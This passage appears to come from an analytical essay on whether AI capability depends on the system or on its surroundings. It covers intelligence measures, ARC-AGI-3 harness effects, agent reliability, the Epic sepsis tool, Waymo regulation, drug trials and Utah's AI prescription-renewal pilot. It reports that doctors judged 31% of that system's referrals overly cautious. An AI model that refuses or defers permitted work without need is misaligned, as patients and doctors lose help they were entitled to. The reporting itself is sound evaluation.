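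This suits a safety tester, who needs to know what a model could do if a determined criminal found the right prompt. It is too generous for the charter definition, because "some set of background conditions" might include an office whose staff had labelled every file, written down every unwritten rule and removed every unusual case. The requirement that the model be trying rules out prompts that give away the answer, but it does not rule out an office prepared in this way. For models in actual use, Harding and Sharadin want the tester to specify which tasks will come up, which conditions the developer has fixed and which the user can change. They regard the result as a more specific ability, tied to that deployment.

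In one of their examples, a man called Kevin has memorised which vases in a collection are genuine Ming and which are forgeries. He can't detect forgeries in general, but an auctioneer who sells only those vases could still usefully employ him. Kevin has the specific ability without the general one, which reverses the usual relation between the two. Similarly, an economy might make work so uniform that a mediocre AI system could do most of it. AI would then in fact outperform people at most valuable work without being especially capable. So surroundings can make up for missing ability as well as hold an able system back.

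### Averaging over every environment

Another way to state an ability without naming its setting is to include all settings in the definition. Legg and Hutter did this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which turns their informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula.

An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent answers with an action. In one of their examples the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many will land heads, and a correct guess wins the coins. Always guessing one is the best policy if the coins are fair. A cleverer agent keeps count and changes its guess if the coins turn out to be biased. An agent's score over all environments is

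Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent: a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far |
| μ | An environment: a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given what has happened so far |
| E | The set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1 |
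| V(μ, π) | The total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, from 0 to 1 |
| K(μ) | The length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ on a chosen "reference machine", an idealised general-purpose computer |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of environment μ, which halves with every extra bit of program |
| Υ(π) | The agent's "universal intelligence" |

Legg and Hutter could not weight infinitely many environments equally, so they favoured simple ones, appealing to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An environment with a ten-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a thirty-bit description has a weight of about a billionth. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it is superb in one fairly complicated environment and useless elsewhere. A crude program that records which actions have led to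 rewards will score higher.

The formula for Υ mentions no employer, law or customer, but the weights in its average determine how much each setting matters. Υ therefore only resembles the system view's ideal of a general ability that depends on no particular setting. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The charter definition gives a further reason for doubt. A program that described an accountant's office, with its clients and their habits, would be extremely long, so success there would add almost nothing to Υ, and an agent could have a high Υ yet be useless in an office. Legg and Hutter question whether humans would score very high, since much of the brain is specialised for handling the human senses.

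The score is also difficult to use in practice, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) set out to approximate the score in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and acknowledged that building a practical test from it is not straightforward.

The choice of reference machine causes a deeper problem. Legg and Hutter point out that switching to another machine changes the length of any shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits. But an environment's weight depends exponentially on that length, so if the fixed number is 20, the weight can change by a factor of about a million.

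Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a different reference machine can give a trivial agent a nearly perfect score. For any routine that a computer can follow, such as always pressing the left button, there is an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent sticks to the routine and gives no reward forever after the first deviation. On some reference machines this environment has such a short description that it dominates the sum. The button-presser then scores close to the maximum, and AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on the old scale, can score close to the minimum. Prediction is safer, because a predictor with bad starting assumptions sees the data anyway and soon corrects itself. An agent that believes any deviation will be a disaster never deviates, so it never sees the evidence that would correct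 it.

Such a machine is contrived, and one might require a "natural" one instead. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers requiring that the chosen machine and a standard machine each be able to imitate the other with a short program, but concludes that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. The formula doesn't tie an agent's score to any single environment, but someone still has to decide how much each environment counts.

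### Software, hardware and a judge

In *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), Bennett calls it "pointless" to make claims about the success of AI software on the basis of the software alone, since a change in the hardware or environment can change the outcome. Bennett writes success as f3(f2(f1)), where f1 is the software, f2 is the hardware, which turns software into behaviour, and f3 is the environment, which turns behaviour into success or failure. The environment includes whoever wanted the software and decides whether it has served its purpose. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), Bennett compares the idea of a software mind in a hardware body to Descartes's idea of a soul that acts on the body through the pineal gland.

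Suppose two programs plan delivery routes overnight. Program A looks up similar days in a huge table, which takes a lot of memory, and finds a route about 5% longer than the best one. Program B searches for the best route, which takes a lot of processing. Two computers are available. The roomy computer has plenty of memory but a slow processor, and the fast computer has a fast processor but little memory. At the early depot, the vans leave at eight and any route within 10% of the best will do. At the strict depot, they leave at noon and the manager rejects any route more than 1% longer than the best.

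| Hardware (f2) | Environment (f3) | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roomy computer | Early depot | Succeeds: ready at 7:50 | Fails: ready at 9:00 |
| Fast computer | Early depot | Fails: runs out of memory | Succeeds: ready at 7:30 |
| Roomy computer | Strict depot | Fails: route 5% too long | Succeeds: ready at 9:00 |
| Fast computer | Strict depot | Fails: runs out of memory | Succeeds: ready at 7:30 |

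Program A is better in the first row, but changing only the computer or only the depot makes B better. A claim that either program is better is incomplete unless it specifies both the computer and the depot.

A claim about f1 alone can still have content. "Program A will have an acceptable route ready by eight at the early depot, on the roomy computer" names a computer and a depot, but it is true of A because of how A works, and it stays true while A is stored unused on a disk. The whole column under A is a fact about A, much as the power to turn locks of a certain shape is a fact about a key. Bennett has shown that a claim about success must mention hardware and environment, which is different from showing that they must share the ability.

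Much of the argument also concerns f2, and a laboratory can deal with that by testing the software on the machines that will run it. Bennett's alternative similarly describes software, hardware and environment together. One system is more adaptable than another if it completes every task the other completes, and more. By that standard, B on the fast computer, which succeeds at both depots, is more adaptable than A on the roomy computer, which succeeds at one. But someone still had to choose which depots to include. To avoid building in a preference among goals, Bennett assumes that all tasks are equally likely, and derives the upper limit on intelligence relative to a fixed vocabulary for describing the world. An employer's tasks are not equally likely, and "economically valuable" is meant to express a preference among them.

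The obvious reply to Bennett is to agree on a standard f2 and f3. In athletics, officials don't accept a 100-metre record if the following wind was stronger than two metres per second, and nobody thinks this makes a sprinter's speed a property of the wind. Agreed conditions would also let us compare programs usefully again, and they need not be natural or universal as long as everyone knows what they are. A firm whose depots are nearly all of the early kind, with roomy computers, should buy A even though B does better in three of the four rows.

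A limitation of the reply is that the ranking holds only under the standard conditions. A laboratory that tests its system on tidy files and a quiet network learns how the system performs with those files and that network. People still have to measure how far that differs from its performance in a real office.

### Surgeons need hospitals too

Human ability also depends on its setting. A surgeon needs a licence, an operating theatre, an anaesthetist and sterile instruments, yet we attribute the competence to her rather than to her and the hospital together. If needing the right surroundings meant that an ability was not one's own, hardly anyone would be competent at anything. Defenders of the system view can argue that, in the same way, an AI system that needs access to data, a legal framework and cooperative colleagues may still be AGI.

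This is a good answer to the category-error charge, which would otherwise apply to surgeons as much as to software. It also means that if we assume the surgeon has her licence and operating theatre when we ask what she can do, a fair comparison should assume the AI system has equivalent permissions and facilities.

But parity does not show that competence has no setting. "She is a competent surgeon" is short for something like "she would operate well in a properly equipped modern hospital". The setting goes unmentioned only because surgeons, patients and examiners share it and know what such a hospital is like. A surgeon of 1840, whose great skill was amputating a leg before the patient died of shock, was competent by the conditions of the day but would endanger patients in a modern operating theatre.

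Trainee surgeons operate under supervision in real hospitals for years before anyone lets them work alone. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the parity argument and ask for the same treatment of AI. If we are to call a system competent in the sense that we call a surgeon competent, it should first complete the equivalent of a residency. This would still be a test of the system, but a laboratory could not finish it before release.

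### Which conditions count as normal

The claim that AI does outperform people at most valuable work is about the world, so nobody could establish it by examining software alone. But the ability to outperform them under normal conditions can be a fact about the system itself. The two camps could agree on both points and still disagree about which conditions count as normal.

Rubber is flexible at room temperature and brittle after being cooled in liquid nitrogen. Both are properties of the rubber, but we call it flexible without naming a temperature because we live at room temperature. For AI at work, there are no agreed normal conditions. They might be those of a drop-in remote worker whose clients send photographs of crumpled receipts, or those of an office that has spent ten years reorganising itself around AI, where receipts arrive as clean data. The same system might do the accounts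 well in the second setting and badly in the first.

Which conditions to assume depends partly on what the answer is for. Someone testing for dangerous abilities should assume very favourable conditions, since a determined criminal would make an effort to create them. An employer deciding whether to hire an accountant or buy a system should assume the office as it is. Someone forecasting AI's effect on the economy by 2035 needs to know what conditions firms and governments will have created by then, which can't be learned by examining the system.

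## What tests show when a system's setting changes

In November 2026 the same model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got two different scores on ARC-AGI-3, the newest set of puzzles in the series that François Chollet began. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that it scored 100% through a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% through the standard harness that ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the test, uses to compare companies.

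### One model, two scores

Each ARC-AGI-3 puzzle is a small game without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, and must experiment to find out what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people can solve every game.

The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how few actions a player takes to finish each level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* uses a human baseline from tests of about 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. A score of 100% means finishing every level in no more actions than the baseline.

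The two harnesses differ in what the model retains between moves. Under the standard harness, the model keeps any notes it writes but loses the private reasoning behind its last move. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses the model developer's own memory features. These carry private reasoning over from one move to the next and condense the conversation when it grows too long.

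GPT-6 Astra had shown a similar gap in September. ARC Prize ran it at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The usual comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, pairs a maximum-effort score with a high-effort one, but the gap between runs with and without the adapter is still 36 points when both use maximum effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* drew attention to the top row, where Astra scores higher with the adapter and no reasoning than at full effort without the adapter. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every effort level.

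OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the higher figure. People then compared it with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the standard harness, and so credited the new model with an improvement that came partly from the harness. Readers of the ARC-AGI-3 column on ARC Prize's *Results* page can make the same mistake, because the column lists scores from both setups without labelling which is which.

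The choice of harness can change which model scores highest. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. On the *Results* page, which lists each model's better score, Astra leads with 100% to Fable's 97.72%.

### How much of the score belongs to the harness

GPT-5.6 Sol best shows what a harness can do, because several groups tested it on the same public games in July 2026. It scored 13.3% on the official harness. For OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders watched it play and found that it worked out each game afresh at every move. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When they kept the model's reasoning and condensed the record instead of deleting old moves, the score rose to 38.3%, and the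 model produced about a sixth as much output.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, outside researchers Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) made Sol write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what had happened so far, and plan its moves inside it. Sol scored 95.35%. The score is somewhat inflated because when a game went badly, they replayed it at higher effort and kept the better result. But OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games, so the same weights scored well below the average person with one harness and far above with another.

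A harness can also contain the answers. The Decoder reports a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game known to the people who had written its harness by hand, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The first score presumably reflects their intelligence more than the model's. ARC Prize keeps its standard harness minimal for this reason, and holds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness.

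This objection is weak against Astra's 100% because the Provider Adapter contains nothing about the games. Bigio and Sanders point out that OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and sells them that way, so they argue that the bare harness tests a product nobody uses. Both sides have a point, since ARC Prize wants to compare models on equal terms, while customers want to know how well the product they can buy works.

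It may not be possible to separate how much each part of a system contributes to its score. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, got 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with an openly available model running on a single graphics processor for nine hours. The agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Frieder also compressed the model and used further training for part of the run. He concludes that no single component explains the result.

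These results are good evidence that a score measures the whole system, not the model alone. If someone says that a model is or isn't AGI because of an ARC score, it is fair to ask which harness it used. But a harness is still software that a company can write, test and ship with the model. None of the scores above changed because an employer reorganised an office or a legislature amended a law, so the 30-point gap between Astra's two results doesn't support the joint view.

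The harness work also went quickly. GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July, and both of the better harnesses existed by the end of the month. In a separate trial, Astra could run its own code and built some of its own tools. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. This is a small example of a system adapting to a task on its own, as Byrnes and Patel expect, in a setting where it needed nobody's permission.

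### Two agents that are right 70% of the time

ARC Prize scores each model on a single run, which is understandable when a run costs tens of thousands of dollars. But an employer can't tell from that score whether the system would do the same thing again.

Narayanan's keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, illustrates the problem by comparing two agents that are both 70% accurate. One always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks and fails on the rest, while the other has a 30% chance of failing each time, whatever the task. Narayanan says none of the agent benchmarks the team examined distinguished between them.

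The difference becomes obvious once the agents repeat their work. Suppose that the second agent's failures are independent of one another, and that we pick a task at random:

| | Agent that always succeeds on the same tasks | Agent that fails at random |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on one attempt | 70% | 70% |
| Gets the same result on a second attempt | 100% | 58% |
| Succeeds five times in a row | 70% | 17% |
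| Succeeds at least once in three attempts | 70% | 97% |

A travel agency that makes ten equally common kinds of booking could give seven of them to the first agent and leave the other three to its staff. Staff would have to check every booking the second agent made, and Narayanan calls that agent "pretty useless" for deployment.

That seems too harsh, given the bottom row. If checking takes little effort, the agency can let the second agent retry until it gets the booking right. It will then beat the first agent, which fails at the same three kinds of booking however often it tries. Programmers can often work this way because rerunning their tests takes almost no effort, but a hospital usually can't. Which agent is more useful therefore depends on the workplace, even though the pattern of failures is a property of the agent.

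### What the reliability study measured

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Stephan Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and others, presents the research behind this part of the keynote. The paper takes its four dimensions from how engineers in safety-critical fields judge reliability. The dimensions are consistency, robustness to small changes, predictability (whether an agent can tell when it has failed, which the keynote calls calibration) and the safety of its failures.

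These four are based on ten or twelve separate measurements, which the team made on two benchmarks. GAIA is a set of questions that an assistant answers by searching the web and using tools, and τ-bench simulates customer service. These measurements are the source of the rise of only five to ten points in reliability that Narayanan contrasted with two years of steeply rising accuracy.

The exact size of that rise depends on which measurements the team combined and how, so it matters less than the contrast with accuracy. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also warns that rankings of agents can change with the sample of tasks, the running conditions and the judge. For agents that act on the outside world or keep memories, it adds two dimensions, namely whether they can recover from a failure and whether people can govern them. The lesson of ARC-AGI-3 presumably applies here too,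 so a better harness might raise reliability without any change to the model. Narayanan recommends building different harnesses for agents that work alone and agents that work with people.

Narayanan infers from the results that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and running without supervision. An agent that pays a company's suppliers needs to be very consistent, while one that helps a novelist doesn't, and might be worse if it were. This explains why a model can be impressive in conversation and still take over very few jobs, even if managers aren't cautious and regulators aren't slow.

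### The sepsis tool

A developer's own tests can be badly misleading, as they were for an older prediction system. Epic, whose records software runs in many American hospitals, offered those hospitals a tool that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early.

According to Epic's figures, its sepsis prediction tool would correctly rank a patient who would develop sepsis above one who would not between 76% and 83% of the time. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Andrew Wong and colleagues, 2021) checked this against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. There, the tool ranked such pairs correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At the alert threshold examined, it missed 1,709 of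 2,552 patients with sepsis, or two thirds. It still raised an alarm for 18% of all stays, and about one alarm in eight was correct.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain part of the failure in *AI as Normal Technology*. The tool's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In the old records that Epic tested it on, a prescription was a very good sign of sepsis, because doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect it. The test therefore counted predictions that doctors had already made as the tool's successes. On a ward, the tool is meant to warn the doctor first, so the prescription comes too late to be useful.

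This looks like a poor tool that was badly tested, rather than a good tool in an unhelpful hospital. A careful tester could have removed the clue and found the problem before any hospital installed the tool. The case is therefore strong evidence against trusting laboratory results, but weaker evidence that competence is partly a property of the surroundings.

A later study by Patrick Lyons and colleagues (2023) is more useful to the joint view. It examined the same tool in nine hospitals in one network and found that the tool's performance varied among them. The hospitals used the same software but had different patients. Someone who holds the system view can correctly reply that "works well on patients of this kind" is still a fact about the tool, but a hospital manager can't use that fact without knowing which kind of patients the hospital has.

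### Paid freelance projects

The best evidence on the other side comes from the Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It tests agents on 240 projects that clients once paid freelancers to do, including architectural plans, video games, product animations and data dashboards. Half had taken the freelancer more than eleven hours.

The agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer and has to produce the finished work. People then judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The score is the percentage of projects the agent passes.

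In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5% of them. Many of the failures were mundane, such as files that would not open, videos that ended early and amateurish drawings. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, more than sixteen times the earlier rate.

Mazeika and colleagues fixed the briefs, the files and the standard of comparison in advance, so the rise must come from better systems. It shows that systems can improve very fast at realistic work while everything around them stays the same. The test can't show how much the surroundings matter, because it keeps them constant, and its results could not have reflected a change in institutions. So although freelance clients, contracts and copyright law changed very little in that time, the rise is not evidence that institutions matter less than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose.

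The projects also leave out much of what freelancers do. Mazeika and colleagues excluded teamwork and work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring. The agent doesn't have to find the client, agree on a price, notice gaps in the brief, or repeatedly revise a logo for someone who can't say what is wrong with it. It also isn't held responsible if its building plans are faulty. Patel's complaint that GPT-6 can't be his video editor is partly about this missing part of the job, since an editor learns over months what a particular customer likes.

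The question about the two agents also applies to a score of 41.3%. Unless a client can tell in advance which 41% of projects will succeed and hand over only those, they have to inspect every one, and inspecting an animation takes some skill.

GPT-6 Astra, the model that led Brockman to welcome reporters to the AGI era, scored about 21% in the same table of results. It had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI, and explained that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. Both numbers come from tests of a system, so the gap between them can be explained without referring to institutions. Animating a product for a client is a different job from solving a puzzle, and Astra was much worse at it.

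### An app for Apple's store

An open-world evaluation gives an agent a job in the real world instead of a simulated one. Evaluators run only a few such jobs and read the record of each closely, whereas a benchmark averages results over hundreds of tasks. In the App Store trial by Narayanan's team, the agent built and submitted a simple app.

Current agents can easily write a simple app. The test is more informative about the rest of the job, which includes forms, certificates, screenshots and a review process that Apple designed for human developers and did not simplify for the test. The agent fitted into that process much as a new employee would, as Byrnes and Patel would predict.

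The trial also depended on arrangements that were in place before it began. Apple gives developer accounts to people and companies, who accept its terms and answer for what they publish, so the agent relied on someone else's standing with Apple. The trial produced only one success, which nobody can repeat exactly. If ten thousand agents began submitting apps every day, Apple would probably change its rules, and later agents would face a different task, unlike agents taking a fixed benchmark.

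### Which observations favour which view

An ideal test between the system view and the joint view would keep a system exactly the same and change only its surroundings. Of the studies here, only the comparison of nine hospitals comes close, and it concerns a simple prediction tool. It favours the joint view, at least to the extent that how well the tool performed varied across the nine hospitals.

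The Remote Labor Index gives the system view its strongest support, because results changed greatly while the surroundings stayed fixed. The reliability study can also be read as support, because it traces much of the gap between performance on tests and performance in jobs to faults that developers can measure and try to repair. ARC-AGI-3 supports the system view against the claim that AGI could be a property of a model alone.

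There is less evidence for the idea that capable systems do their own adapting, but what exists supports it. Astra wrote its own tools for games it had never seen, and an agent got through Apple's submission process. In both cases, the agent could overcome the obstacles through its own work. No system in these tests needed a licence of its own, a customer's trust or a regulator's approval, so the tests don't show what happens when one does.

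## Whether law, industry and infrastructure hold capable systems back

Outside a test, a system can fail to do a job because it lacks an ability, because it lacks a complement, or because someone refuses permission. A driverless car that cannot read a police officer's hand signals lacks an *ability*. A shopping agent with no way to pay lacks a *complement*, meaning something that other people have to build or supply. A city that bars the car from its streets refuses *permission*, even if the car drives well.

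Better software supplies missing abilities by definition, and it sometimes removes the need for a complement. It can overcome a refusal only if the people refusing care how well it performs. The strongest support for the joint view therefore comes from cases where a capable system goes unused for reasons unrelated to its performance.

### Driverless cars in fourteen cities

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, sells taxi rides in driverless cars. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the service opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing it to 14 cities. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas and cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but only dozens in some of the newer cities.

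California's regulator publishes ride counts, and *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, about 51,000 a day. Based on Bloomberg's fleet estimates, that is roughly 24 rides per car per day. The cars carried no passenger for nearly half their miles. Taxis with human drivers also travel empty between fares, but at that rate Waymo pays for almost two miles of driving for every mile with a passenger.

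So the cars can do the job. Several other things had to change before they could do it for the public.

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a company's cars may drive themselves on public roads, first with a safety driver, then without one, and finally in commercial service. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. In August 2023, the commission let Waymo and Cruise, which General Motors owned, sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

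That October, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about twenty feet while trying to pull over. Within weeks, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Waymo, which did the same work under the same law, kept its permits.

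**Maps.** Before carrying passengers in a new area, Waymo drives through it and makes a detailed map of the lanes, kerbs and signals. Waymo can build this complement itself, and mapping no longer seems to slow expansion much. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in late October 2026 the company was adding that coverage across five areas within a week. Tesla is trying to build cars that don't need such maps, so better software may eventually remove this obstacle.

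**Remote assistance.** When a Waymo car encounters a confusing situation, it can send a question to a person in an office. The person may suggest a route around a blocked lane, but the car does the driving. In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 of these assistants were on duty at any time, for about 3,000 cars. That is far fewer people than a taxi firm needs, but the service still depends on them, as a power cut in San Francisco showed in December 2025. The cars were programmed to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but some of them still requested confirmation. With lights out across the city, requests piled up, cars stood still at junctions, and Waymo suspended the service. It then changed the software so that the cars would handle an outage more decisively.

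**Liability.** A taxi driver who causes a crash can lose her licence, and her insurer pays the victim. With no driver, the company has to take her place, and California requires it to show that it can pay $5 million in damages. Traffic fines took longer to sort out. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. A state law now lets officers issue a notice to the company instead, but it took effect in July 2026, years after driverless taxis began carrying paying passengers in the state.

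The best safety evidence comes from Waymo itself. Its researcher Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates of human crash rates in the same cities, and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injuries. Serious crashes are rare, so the second figure has a wide margin of error. The United States has about one traffic death per 80 million miles driven, so the study covered too few miles to show much about deaths, though Waymo has driven many more since. The cars also have faults that human drivers mostly don't. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after cars in Austin repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off.

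### The same car in Miami and New York

Anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa has been able to hail a driverless car since 14 October 2026, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Nobody can do so in New York City, because state law requires a driver to keep a hand on the wheel and allows exceptions for testing only if a person is in the driver's seat. In August 2025 the city allowed Waymo to test up to eight cars on those terms. In early 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited commercial services elsewhere in the state, but she withdrew the plan in February because it lacked support in the legislature.

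Texas took the opposite approach with a 2017 law that let companies run driverless cars without a special permit and stopped cities from adding their own rules. The state added an authorisation requirement only in 2025, when the cars were already on the streets of Austin.

Driving conditions could explain some of the difference between New York and Texas, since Manhattan has dense crowds, double-parked lorries and snow. But New York's law also applies to an empty suburban road in July, and even a car that never crashed would break it. This is a clear case of refused permission. Better driving alone won't overcome it, although a longer safety record might persuade legislators to change the law.

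Kapoor and colleagues cite the resistance to self-driving cars, "despite their being safer than humans", as an example of preserving the status quo for its own sake. That description seems fair for a rule that takes no account of safety. But taxi drivers who oppose the cars are defending their income, which they could lose however safe the cars are.

The system view and the joint view lead to different descriptions of Waymo's cars in New York, but to the same forecast of no rides there until the law changes.

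### What instant drug discovery would save

Narayanan's main example of an external bottleneck is the clinical trial. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he says that trials often require thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. That range fits the whole development of a drug better than it fits the trials alone. Steven Paul and colleagues, who worked at the drug company Eli Lilly, published a widely used breakdown in 2010:

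| Stage | What happens | Typical length | Share of drugs that go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Chemists choose a target in the body and design a compound that acts on it | 4.5 years | – |
| Preclinical | Researchers test the compound in animals and cells | 1 year | 69% |
| Phase I | A few dozen people take it, mainly to test safety | 1.5 years | 54% |
| Phase II | Up to a few hundred patients take it, to see whether it works | 2.5 years | 34% |
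| Phase III | Hundreds or thousands of patients take part in a comparison | 2.5 years | 70% |
| Review and launch | The regulator examines the results | 1.5 years | 91% |

Bringing a drug to patients takes 13.5 years in total. If an AI system made discovery instantaneous, nine years would remain, so each drug would arrive 1.5 times as fast. Even if animal testing also took no time, patients would still wait eight years.

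AI could also increase the number of drugs that succeed. Multiplying the last four percentages shows that about 12% of the drugs that enter Phase I reach the market. Most of the failures come in Phase II, often because the drug does not work. If better science doubled the Phase II success rate to 68%, twice as many drugs would reach the market, though none would arrive sooner. An AI system that chose better compounds could do a lot of good before anyone reformed the trials.

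Trials exist because nobody can reliably predict what a new drug will do in a human body. The obstacle is mostly a missing complement, evidence, which takes time to gather, just as the bank in the earlier example has to wait for its loans to fall due. This obstacle would shrink if software could make the prediction. Kapoor and colleagues ask what stands in the way of testing drugs in computer simulations, known as *in-silico* testing. Someone would have to show that the simulation was accurate, presumably by comparing it with many ordinary trials, and then a regulator would have to accept its results.

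People can also shorten trials without any new science. Pfizer and BioNTech began testing their Covid-19 vaccine on people in spring 2020 and had authorisation by December. They overlapped the phases, regulators examined data as it came in, and the virus was so common that enough participants caught it within months. Trials for most diseases would not produce results that quickly. Dementia, for example, progresses slowly, so a drug that slows it takes a long time to show its effect.

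### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced a programme in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. It is the first state-approved programme in the United States in which an AI system takes part in prescribing, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

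A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The system checks a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illnesses. If everything is in order, it sends the renewal to her pharmacy. Otherwise it refers her to a doctor.

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. For twelve months, with one possible extension, the state's licensing division will not act against Doctronic for practising without a licence. The system may renew only listed medicines, for 30, 60 or 90 days, and the list excludes controlled drugs. Patients keep their right to sue. Either the office or the company can end the arrangement at any time for any reason.

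Supervision loosens in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor approves each renewal before it goes out. For the next 1,000, doctors check every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a doctor at any stage.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results of the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one of the two accepted the renewal 97% of the time. Doctors considered 31% of the system's referrals on medical grounds overly cautious.

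The system seems able to do most of the task and to err on the side of asking for help. But the sample was small, and the doctors who judged the system worked with the company that sells it. The state has begun an independent review. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state's own status report after about three months, records no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit. It also mentions that outside testers found weaknesses when they tried to misuse the system.

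After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, which the agreement limits to 250 patients. Either few patients had come forward or the state was in no hurry to start the next phase. A doctor still approved every renewal, so the programme had saved doctors less work than intended.

Doctors' organisations objected. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the agreement only afterwards and called for its immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was reviewing every refill. The American College of Physicians argued that renewals are often harder than they look, because a request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. A critic in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. At that point the only published study of the technology was by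 the company's scientists, and it concerned diagnosis rather than refills.

The College's objection is partly about a complement, the patient's medical records. A patient's doctor may have blood tests on file that Doctronic never sees. More capable software could ask for these results but could not produce them itself. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to make access to the records a condition of the pilot, and points out that human doctors also renew prescriptions with incomplete information.

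Permission was easier to get than the medical researcher example might suggest. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the federal drug regulator signalled that it would not intervene. Bruce reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026) that by October 2026 the state had four pilots of such programs, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. According to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026), one pilot lets an AI system issue a patient's first prescription for acne treatment, but doctors must still review every case.

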